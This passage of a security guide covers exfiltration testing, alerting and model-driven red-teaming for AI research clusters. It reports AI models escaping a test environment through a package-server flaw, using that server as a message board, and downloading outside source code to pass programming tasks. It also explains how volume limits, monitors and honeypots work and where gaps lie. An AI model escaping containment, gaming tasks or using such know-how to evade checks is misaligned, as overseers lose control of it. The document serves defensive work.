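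GitHub is a good first test. The proxy should block the push if path rules permit only fetching, and GitHub itself should reject it if there is a tenant restriction but no path rules. If the file arrives, either the allowlist entry is too broad or the proxy has stopped decrypting traffic to that host. For cloud storage, the team should try both the job's normal credential and the outside account's, because some controls stop only one of them.

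If the small file gets through, the team can repeat the upload with several gigabytes of random data before closing the route. This shows whether the volume limit works and how long the alert takes to reach a person. The head of the response team should know about the exercise in advance, but the person on call shouldn't.

### A schedule

NIST's control SC-7(10), which the SL5 draft includes, requires an organisation to prevent the theft of information and to "conduct exfiltration tests". The organisation chooses how often, and the draft doesn't set an interval either. For a research cluster, these would be reasonable:

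| Test | When | Passing result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few forbidden connections | At the start of every sandbox | All fail |
| Full connection test for each job class | Daily | Only the permitted connection succeeds |
| Upload to an outside account | Monthly, and after approval of any host that accepts uploads | No file arrives |
| Volume limit, from several machines at once | Quarterly | The total stays under the limit and an alert reaches someone |
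| Jobs with known results | After any tightening of the rules | Results don't change |
| Search for indirect routes | Twice a year | Testers find no way out through a shared service |

The first four tests should also run after every change to Kubernetes, the network plugin, the machines' operating system, the proxy, the firewall or the software that creates pods. These changes can remove a protection even if nobody edits the allowlist. Upgrading a few machines first and running the tests on them limits the damage from a bad upgrade.

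Together, the volume limit and the tests cap how much data a thief can take through a fault in the controls. A fault that appears just after a daily test can last for a day, which is long enough to send ten terabytes at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could take only 108 gigabytes before the next test. The cap holds only if the fault doesn't also open a route around the volume limit, which is another reason to put the limit on the physical link.

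### Alerts on new destinations

Between tests, the proxy's log can show when a class of jobs contacts a host for the first time. If the log records the sandbox, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, an alert can identify the job as well as the host. A short allowlist of exact names produces few such alerts, but a wildcard entry can produce many because each new name under the domain counts as a first contact.

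Staff should also get an alert when a job uses an entry that has been idle for months, or when a host that normally sends data to the cluster starts receiving a lot. Decoys can reveal a thief who stays under the volume limit, because any contact with one is suspicious. OpenAI is installing tripwires, and Anthropic uses honeypots, which are fake systems that no legitimate job needs.

Unexpectedly good results in training and testing are another warning sign. Liu and colleagues deliberately opened the network and left the git histories intact for 60 attempts at programming tasks. The success rate was 65%, compared with 50% when neither was available, and 7 of the 39 successful attempts involved downloading source code from outside.

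An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June 2026, 11 days before the July escape, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning ports in its research environment. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation that was using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call responders advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from the software that monitors its models' reasoning. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit alerts about outbound traffic from jobs that can read model weights.

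### Using models to test the controls

OpenAI's August 2026 plan includes tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. The tests will look for flaws in software, shared services and configuration together, because a route out may combine several small faults. Existing red teams, which attack the company's own systems, are doing the first assessments, and OpenAI wants to move towards continuous testing by AI agents. It is also adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

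Models are good at finding indirect routes. A fixed list of test connections wouldn't have found the package server flaw that models used in July.

A model that is good at this work is also dangerous to run, since the July escape began in a test of hacking ability. Testing should happen on a copy of the cluster with the same rules but no valuable weights or working credentials. A separate firewall should let that copy reach only the laboratory's own outside server, so that a successful escape ends there.

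A clean result may mean that the controls are sound or that the model missed something. To tell these apart, staff can plant a fault, such as a service that forwards requests to the outside server, before some of the tests. If the model misses the planted fault, its clean results are weak evidence that the controls are sound.
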